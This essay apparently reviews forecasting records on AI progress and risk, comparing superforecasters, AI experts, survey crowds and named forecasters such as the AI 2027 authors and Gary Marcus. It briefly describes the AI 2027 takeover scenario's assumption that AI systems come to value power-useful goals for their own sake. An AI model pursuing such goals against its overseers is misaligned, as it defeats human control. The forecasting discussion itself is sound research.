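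The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. That made them more accurate about AI, where progress sped up, and less accurate about climate technology, where it stalled. Perhaps the AI experts understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed. But specialists may also tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky that AI progress sped up. Two climate questions and one AI boom are too little evidence to distinguish these explanations.

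### Why the overall scores were so close

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The gap was not statistically significant. Since the superforecasters did worse on the AI benchmarks, they must have done better on other questions.

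Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

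Over the whole set of questions, a rule that always predicts no change was at least as accurate as the typical individual. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal, so the overall score is weak evidence of who understood AI.

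### Did the accurate forecasters share a view of the risk?

The tournament's most important result for the dispute between the camps is that participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of various long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

The institute also sorted the participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared each quartile's median estimate of each risk by 2100. The median for AI extinction would fall from the least accurate quartile to the most accurate if better forecasters tended to be skeptics, and rise if they tended to be worried. The institute found no consistent pattern in either direction. It estimated the uncertainty in each median with a 95% bootstrap interval, which is calculated by repeatedly resampling the group's members at random. With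 169 participants, each quartile had only about 42 people, so a modest trend could easily go undetected.

If all 169 participants entered the calculation, a true correlation of about 0.21 between accuracy and risk estimates would have had an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, by a standard power analysis. A smaller correlation would have had a lower chance. This is fairly reassuring, because a correlation of 0.21 would mean that accuracy accounted for less than 5% of the variation in people's risk estimates. The data are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all good short-range forecasters are on the same side, whether concerned or skeptical. For the 30 AI experts alone, the correlation needed for the same 80% chance rises to about 0.49, so accuracy could be quite strongly related to concern among them without the tournament detecting it.

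Also, 38 questions don't measure skill very well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a blog post by a participant in an earlier forecasting project, puts the number needed to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones at around 100. Luck in the scores pulls any correlation toward zero. As an illustration, if skill explained 80% of the variation between people's scores on 100 questions and luck explained the rest (a reliability of 0.8), the usual formula for shortening a test would give 38 questions a reliability of 0.60. A true correlation of 0.28 between skill and risk estimates would then shrink to 0.28 × √0.60, or about 0.22, which the tournament would fail to detect about one time in five.

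The accuracy score also pools subjects, so a participant who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen could end up in the middle of the ranking. For the dispute about AI, it would be more useful to know whether participants who were more accurate on the AI questions gave higher risk estimates. As a group, the experts were closer on the AI benchmarks and more worried about AI, but the two groups differ in many other ways. An individual's AI score would be even noisier than the overall score, because it would rest on only four closely related benchmarks.

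### Forecasting the other forecasters

Before any questions resolved, reciprocal scoring in the tournament seemed to offer better evidence for the skeptics. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that won't resolve in time to pay the forecasters. The organizer divides people with strong track records into two independent teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

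To explain why this would produce honest estimates, Karger and colleagues use the example of three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same answer, then the others can win only by doing it too, and their best guess about the careful forecaster's answer becomes their own best guess about the truth.

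In a randomized experiment, Karger and colleagues found that people scored with reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no accuracy incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

The method has known weaknesses. A forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to report what they will say instead of an honest estimate. Karger and colleagues answer that this stops being a good strategy when the others have strong track records, but nobody has a track record on human extinction. A forecaster also gains nothing from using a fact that the other team won't find. A large team is more likely to find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance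 that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Team size helps less with an argument that most people hear and find unconvincing.

In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk, both within each group and between the groups. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The gap was much larger among AI experts, with a median of 0.24% for the top fifth and 3% for the whole group.

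The reported link is real but is weak evidence that the lower estimates are better. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. As the institute acknowledges, superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may just know each other's views.

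The experts' result may also reflect people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. An expert whose own risk estimate was close to the superforecasters' would then predict their figure well without any special insight, while a very worried expert would guess too high. Consistent with this, the five top-scoring experts had medians closer to the superforecasters' than to those of their fellow experts.

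A more basic problem is that the 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring as an incentive. It showed that people try harder and do better when paid this way, not that the highest scorers are the best judges of distant risks. According to the institute, reciprocal accuracy does correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but a group of forecasters can share the same error. Anyone who had predicted that superforecasters would give Olympiad gold by July 2025 a 2.3% chance would have earned a perfect reciprocal score on that question, even though the event happened.

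The resolved questions weaken the case further. If high reciprocal scores were a good sign of general accuracy, and high scorers gave lower estimates of risk, we might expect the most accurate short-range forecasters to give lower estimates too, but they didn't. Both premises could still hold, since two moderate correlations can easily combine into one too small for the tournament to detect. But so far the skeptics' argument rests on forecasters' accuracy in predicting opinions, with no support from their accuracy in predicting events.

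### Were the worried experts right?

The four AI outcomes surprised the worried experts less than the skeptical superforecasters, but the experts still gave them an average probability of less than 25%. Saying that the experts were right and the superforecasters were wrong is therefore too generous to the experts, even as a claim about capabilities.

A larger problem is that the published scores compare experts with superforecasters rather than people who were worried about AI with people who weren't. Some experts were skeptics, and the experts who predicted the benchmark scores well may not have been the ones who feared extinction. The organizers did compare the forecasts of the participants most and least concerned about AI, and found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators", according to a reader who quoted the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.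 If the two groups made similar short-run forecasts, their accuracy could not have differed much, whatever happened.

The benchmark results weaken one argument for low risk. According to summaries that the Forecasting Research Institute published, several teams had written that AI forecasters have a history of being too optimistic about progress, and one advised taking such predictions "with a grain of salt". On these four questions, the forecasters who expected the most progress were closest to the truth. The results don't affect the other arguments for low risk. The most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, because millions live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

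A survey after the tournament gives some evidence of how much the superforecasters' extinction estimates depended on their expectations about AI progress. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When participants assumed that it would arrive by then, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This reduced the gap between the groups from a factor of about nine to a factor of six. Even assuming AGI, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without that assumption. The survey did not cover AGI arriving much sooner, such as by 2030, which might have raised the superforecasters' estimates further.

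### What resolves in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Among the AI questions in that set, the groups differ most clearly on whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. The question depends on one person's opinion, which makes it easy to resolve but a slightly odd measure of progress.

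The Forecasting Research Institute also lists questions about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, the share of adults in wealthy countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. The economic questions will be especially useful because AI could keep passing tests without changing employment much. The remaining climate questions cover global temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen, and carbon capture. Other questions cover nuclear weapons and public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

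The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve, but survival until then would be even weaker evidence for the superforecasters' figure than survival until 2100, favoring it by a factor of only about 1.003. The institute will learn more by checking whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 are still accurate in 2030, because every attempt to judge long-run forecasts by short-run ones assumes that skill lasts at least that long.

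## Which camp has forecast AI capabilities better since 2024?

Nobody has yet published forecasting scores since 2024 that separate people who fear an AI catastrophe from people who do not. In the few results that come close, most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the groups expecting the fastest progress generally missed by less. Forecasters in an earlier contest, which began in 2021, also underestimated AI progress.

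### The contests of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, and competed for $5,000 in prizes on each question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the first forecasts with the outcomes. On MATH, a set of competition problems that the XPT later used, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was 68%. Both outcomes fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions.

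The forecasters had some excuses, since the record MATH result came out on the day of the deadline and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that faced no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The score that AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse.

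Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on one of the four benchmarks, which tested robustness, meaning how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered to fool them. This result partly offsets the faster-than-forecast progress on the other three, but it also adds to the evidence of danger, because AI turned out both more capable and less robust than the forecasters expected.

The next year's forecasts were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH outcome fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own distribution and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts below Metaculus, and the XPT's superforecasters below the experts. These two placements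 were provisional because the XPT had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt could only compare its forecasts with Metaculus's forecasts for that year. The outcomes later confirmed that the XPT's experts had been closer than its superforecasters.

### A mostly concerned crowd forecasts 2025

The best evidence about the concerned camp comes from the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped analyze. The organizers ran it from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), and recruited 421 respondents, mainly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of that group had five years or less.

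Three quarters of the respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Half expected HLMI, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. "Extremely bad" covers more than existential catastrophe, so some of the worried respondents may not meet the threshold for the concerned camp, but most of the sample probably did.

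The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Figure at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
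| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

RE-Bench scores are relative to a human reference solution, which scores 1. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, so the interval figure for OSWorld may be based on the older number.

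The crowd forecast the benchmarks well. Across all five, about 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended 80%. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were about 7 points too low on average, so the crowd slightly underestimated progress. Most of that error came from Cybench, a hacking test on which some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. That was a mistake about what companies would report more than about capability. The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because the forecasts from before and after the o3 announcement erred in opposite directions.

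The revenue forecasts were much further off. The starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the gap, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8 times. Misreading the question probably doesn't explain the rest. The question was about annualized revenue, meaning December's revenue times twelve, which is much larger than the year's total in a fast-growing company. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly used annualized figures and only two clearly used the year's total, although the other 22 were vague.

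### Did people with short timelines do better?

Epoch AI directly compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, using their scores on the five benchmarks, where a higher score is better. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so this gap is tiny. The p-value was 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

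The lack of a significant difference is informative because the comparison was fairly precise. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 in favor of the early group to 0.24 in favor of the late group. A large advantage for either group is therefore unlikely, at least for these five related benchmarks in this one year. The early group did tend to forecast higher scores, but the outcomes happened to fall where neither higher nor lower forecasts had much of an advantage.

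This doesn't show a tie between the concerned and skeptical camps, because timelines and risk estimates measure different things. Someone can expect HLMI within five years and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2060 and think it will probably kill everyone. Timelines also don't reliably show how much benchmark progress someone expects. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has much shorter timelines. An important difference between them is how well they think benchmark scores measure progress toward HLMI, so they could forecast similar scores and still disagree about when it will arrive.

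The sample may also have included few skeptics. If half of the respondents expected HLMI after 2030, and only a quarter of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or less, then at least half of those with later timelines put it above 10%, even if all the less worried respondents were in that group. So most of the people Epoch AI was comparing were worried about AI, whatever their timelines.

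The survey could support a better comparison. AI Digest explained in May 2025 that its organizers asked respondents about risk partly to find out whether people who saw high or low risk made better forecasts. But the published comparison of scores uses only timelines.

Some forecasters who are strongly concerned about AI have been accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff, who work on scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous within years, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The one who came 41st had answered before o3, and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did so. Each of the three did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where they had expected too much progress. These are only the staff who agreed to share their names, so they may not be typical even of their own organization.

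### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the same survey and has since reviewed those forecasts and a new set for 2026. She writes that people are "utterly unprepared" for what AI might do in the next few years, but she thinks most likely nothing too extreme will happen by the end of 2026.

For 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to the review on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's revenue forecast of $17 billion was a little over half the actual figure. Cotra noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

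Cotra made new forecasts in January 2026, and this time underestimated capabilities. One forecast was for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model's horizon was then nearly five hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very imprecise (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But on 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model succeeded at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon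 would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones in 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI systems had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and achieving perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably also produce a simple visual novel. From the harder list, they had found mathematical results worthy of a top journal, though perhaps not written them up well enough to publish. They were nowhere near organizing a wedding. Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and video and logistics roughly on schedule.

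Cotra's probabilities imply that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and on a generous reading it had completed four by mid-August. Cotra warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Still, the forecasts have not been too bullish so far, though several people whose judgment Cotra respects said in January that they probably were.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

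Most participants in the 2025 survey volunteered because they already followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) more deliberately. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and it plans to continue through 2028. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Their forecasts differed little by profession. When the institute compared the expert groups on questions about AI progress, about 8% of the comparisons were statistically significant, close to the 5% expected by chance.

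Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 already looked too low well before then. The table includes figures from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
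| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The median expert did not expect the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to reach 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

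The size of this error is uncertain because the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the announcement pointed out, and luck on a few of them could change the result. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% is equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. By a standard calculation, a system that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score at the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15. The forecast was too low by either score.

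The time-horizon forecast shows the source of the error more clearly. This question used a stricter version of METR's measure, the longest task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. If it doubled every seven months, which is close to the trend that Cotra described, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the median expert's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts had apparently done no worse than the trend, which was too slow. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October thought this was on track.

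Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. In 2022 they gave every AI milestone in the XPT a lower probability than experts did. In the spring of 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society more than experts had since the previous summer, because they had been further behind and had more to correct.

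### The closest thing to a comparison of camps

Both the 2025 survey and the panel covered FrontierMath, which allows a rough comparison between a mostly worried group and a broader group of experts. Around the turn of 2025, the survey's respondents forecast a score of 40% for the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7%. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most of the panel. The typical panelist therefore expected a lower score than the survey's respondents did, despite forecasting for a year later and having at least seven months more information.

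This evidence favors the worried group, but only on one benchmark. Its members had chosen to take an AI forecasting survey, many worked in the field, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Any of these could explain their accuracy better than their fear of catastrophe does. The panelists may also have expected slower progress because of the lull after o3's sudden jump.

A proper test would check whether panelists who see more risk made better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe, but it has not published such an analysis. It now has the necessary information, because in May and June 2026 it asked panelists for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The median expert's answer for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly by 2030 and 10% if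 it progresses rapidly.

The order of the questions will complicate the analysis, because panelists gave these risk estimates after seeing AI beat many of their forecasts from 2025. Those who had predicted slow progress might have raised their risk estimates in response, while those who had predicted fast progress might have left theirs unchanged. Such reactions would alter the relationship between risk estimates and accuracy. The cleanest comparison would use only capability forecasts that panelists made after stating their risk estimates, and few of those have resolved yet.

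### Who underestimated progress most

Todd compared forecasts from a wider range of groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd estimates that developments they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

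That is a generous way to grade the company leaders, since an event that arrives after 18 months has taken three times as long as they predicted. Their public statements are also vaguer than the panel's questions, so nobody can score them the same way. But if Todd is roughly right about them, their record illustrates why it is important to distinguish expecting fast progress from fearing catastrophe. Executives have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not they think it is dangerous.

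Todd scored many forecasts before their deadlines, when they could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high. But early scoring can't explain the largest misses. Most panelists expected scores below 32% on FrontierMath, and scores have already reached 94%, so no result in the remaining months could make those forecasts accurate.

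Todd attributes the misses to a speedup in AI progress in 2024 and to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, a reasonable compromise at the time. Todd also admits to misjudging the shape of the curve. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark on which AI barely scores can be much closer to being solved than it looks.

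If the faster trend is the main explanation, most of the errors in 2026 have a single cause, so they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than there are questions.

### What almost nobody expected in mathematics

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about future milestones in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

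In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the problem of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late.

People who expected fast progress had not foreseen this either. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027, and had assumed a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A single event that was given a 10% chance is weak evidence of bias, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance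 at 50% or more by 2030.

### How widely forecasters share the lean

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022 and again in 2026, and superforecasters also underestimated it in between. The 2022 miss was due to a language model that Google had trained on mathematical text, and later misses were due to larger models and then to systems that reason at length before answering. Because the same error recurred for different reasons, it is fairly good evidence of a bias toward expecting slow progress, especially among generalist forecasters and typical researchers. People who expected fast progress have a more mixed record. The 2025 survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks, while Cotra overestimated progress on most of them and then underestimated progress the next year.

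Researchers' revisions also suggest that they underestimate AI progress. Forecasters who use all the available information should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. The AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, as Sarma and colleagues note, and the LEAP panel's expectations of AI's impact rose again in 2026. Two revisions in the same direction could be a coincidence, but people who keep underestimating progress would also revise this way.

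Researchers' tendency to underestimate AI progress may be recent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that on the broadest summary they had been "just right". That was in 2023, when many of the milestones had not yet been reached. If the judgment holds, researchers were slow to notice that progress had sped up, but they don't always underestimate it.

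The optimists deserve limited credit for the same reason. When progress speeds up, whoever gives the highest forecasts will be closest, whether they understood why or just give high forecasts every year. The best available check is SWE-bench Verified in 2025, where progress was slower than the survey's respondents expected and the more bullish forecasters did worse. A general slowdown would be a much stronger test, but there has not been one since 2024.

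Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Smaller changes still came faster than expected. For example, most LEAP panelists thought AI would assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, roughly the same share as a year earlier, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The correct forecasts about GDP and employment do little to show which camp forecasts better, because people on all sides made them and a rule that always predicts no change would have made them too.

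## What do scorecards of named forecasters and public bets add?

People who publish forecasts under their own names often also say how dangerous they think AI is, so readers can link their records to the concerned or skeptical camp, which most surveys don't allow. But named forecasters usually choose which claims to make, and many grade themselves.

### AI 2027 and its pace

The concerned camp's most detailed record comes from the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers so that people can check the story against events.

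The group graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, if a company reaches a given revenue in six months in the scenario but takes twelve in reality, the pace for revenue is 50%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

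Individual results varied widely around the average. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as they had predicted. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than their prediction of $18 billion.

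The average also depends on choices that the group made after seeing the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%. The group thought this gave computing power too much weight, so it averaged by category instead, which gives 58% to 66%. Its preference for the less flattering result is some reassurance about its honesty. The group also had to choose a baseline for coding time horizons, because its published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace that the group's model actually implied.

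In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo took 75% as the best single figure. The AI Futures Project had also changed the list of predictions, so the rise doesn't show that progress sped up between February and August. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the group's chosen survey measure. The group also saw no sign of China's government merging the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

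### Why an honest scenario can run too fast

A pace below 100% shows that the story was too fast, but not that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave biased probabilities, because they never meant the story to be their median forecast. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year because a project can be many years late but only a little early.

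They wrote the scenario one period at a time, each continuing from the one before, which could make its timeline faster still. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the likelier duration at every stage will describe a project that takes 20 months. But all five stages take four months only about 8% of the time, and the median total is 36 months. Someone who later graded the story would typically find that events had moved at 20/36, or 56%, of its pace, even though every probability behind it was correct.

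The scenario has AI taking over programming in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median forecast of 2030. Steady progress toward 2030 would have meant 34% to 40% of the scenario's pace, so the measured pace of 65% was faster than Lifland's forecast implied. This comparison is rough, since Lifland may have expected quick early progress and later delays.

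The same caution applies to the story's details. The scenario assumes that AI systems come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled giving this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance and explained that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. If the assumption turns out to be wrong, the authors will have been right to doubt it.

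A real test of bias requires the group's probabilities, and such a test came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% under their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates.

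So a group that might seem prone to alarm had underestimated how fast AI would speed up its own development. That is only one outcome, and it rests on a rough estimate for one company. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepts METR's findings but suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the speedup. Tadepalli also argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. They don't show whether AI that excels at this research would soon outperform experts in every other field, which is what people with long timelines usually doubt.

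The group's revisions don't fit a constant lean toward early dates either. Forecasters who always expected AI too soon would have had to keep postponing their dates, but this group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it became November 2027. By November 2026, all the authors thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

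*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is another example of a concerned forecaster underestimating AI. It compares software tasks whose results are easy to check with METR's ordinary test tasks. Its author had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long when checking was easy, but the actual figure seemed to be about 20 times.

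### The skeptics' predictions

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, has published some of the most checkable predictions on the skeptical side. But he may not belong to the skeptical camp, because he mainly doubts what current systems can do and has also worried about rapid progress without matching progress on aligning AI with human values.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) made 17 high-confidence, six medium-confidence and two low-confidence predictions. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. One of these was that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses, and it was clearly right. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing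 to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Nothing comparable to the successful coding agents appeared outside programming that year.

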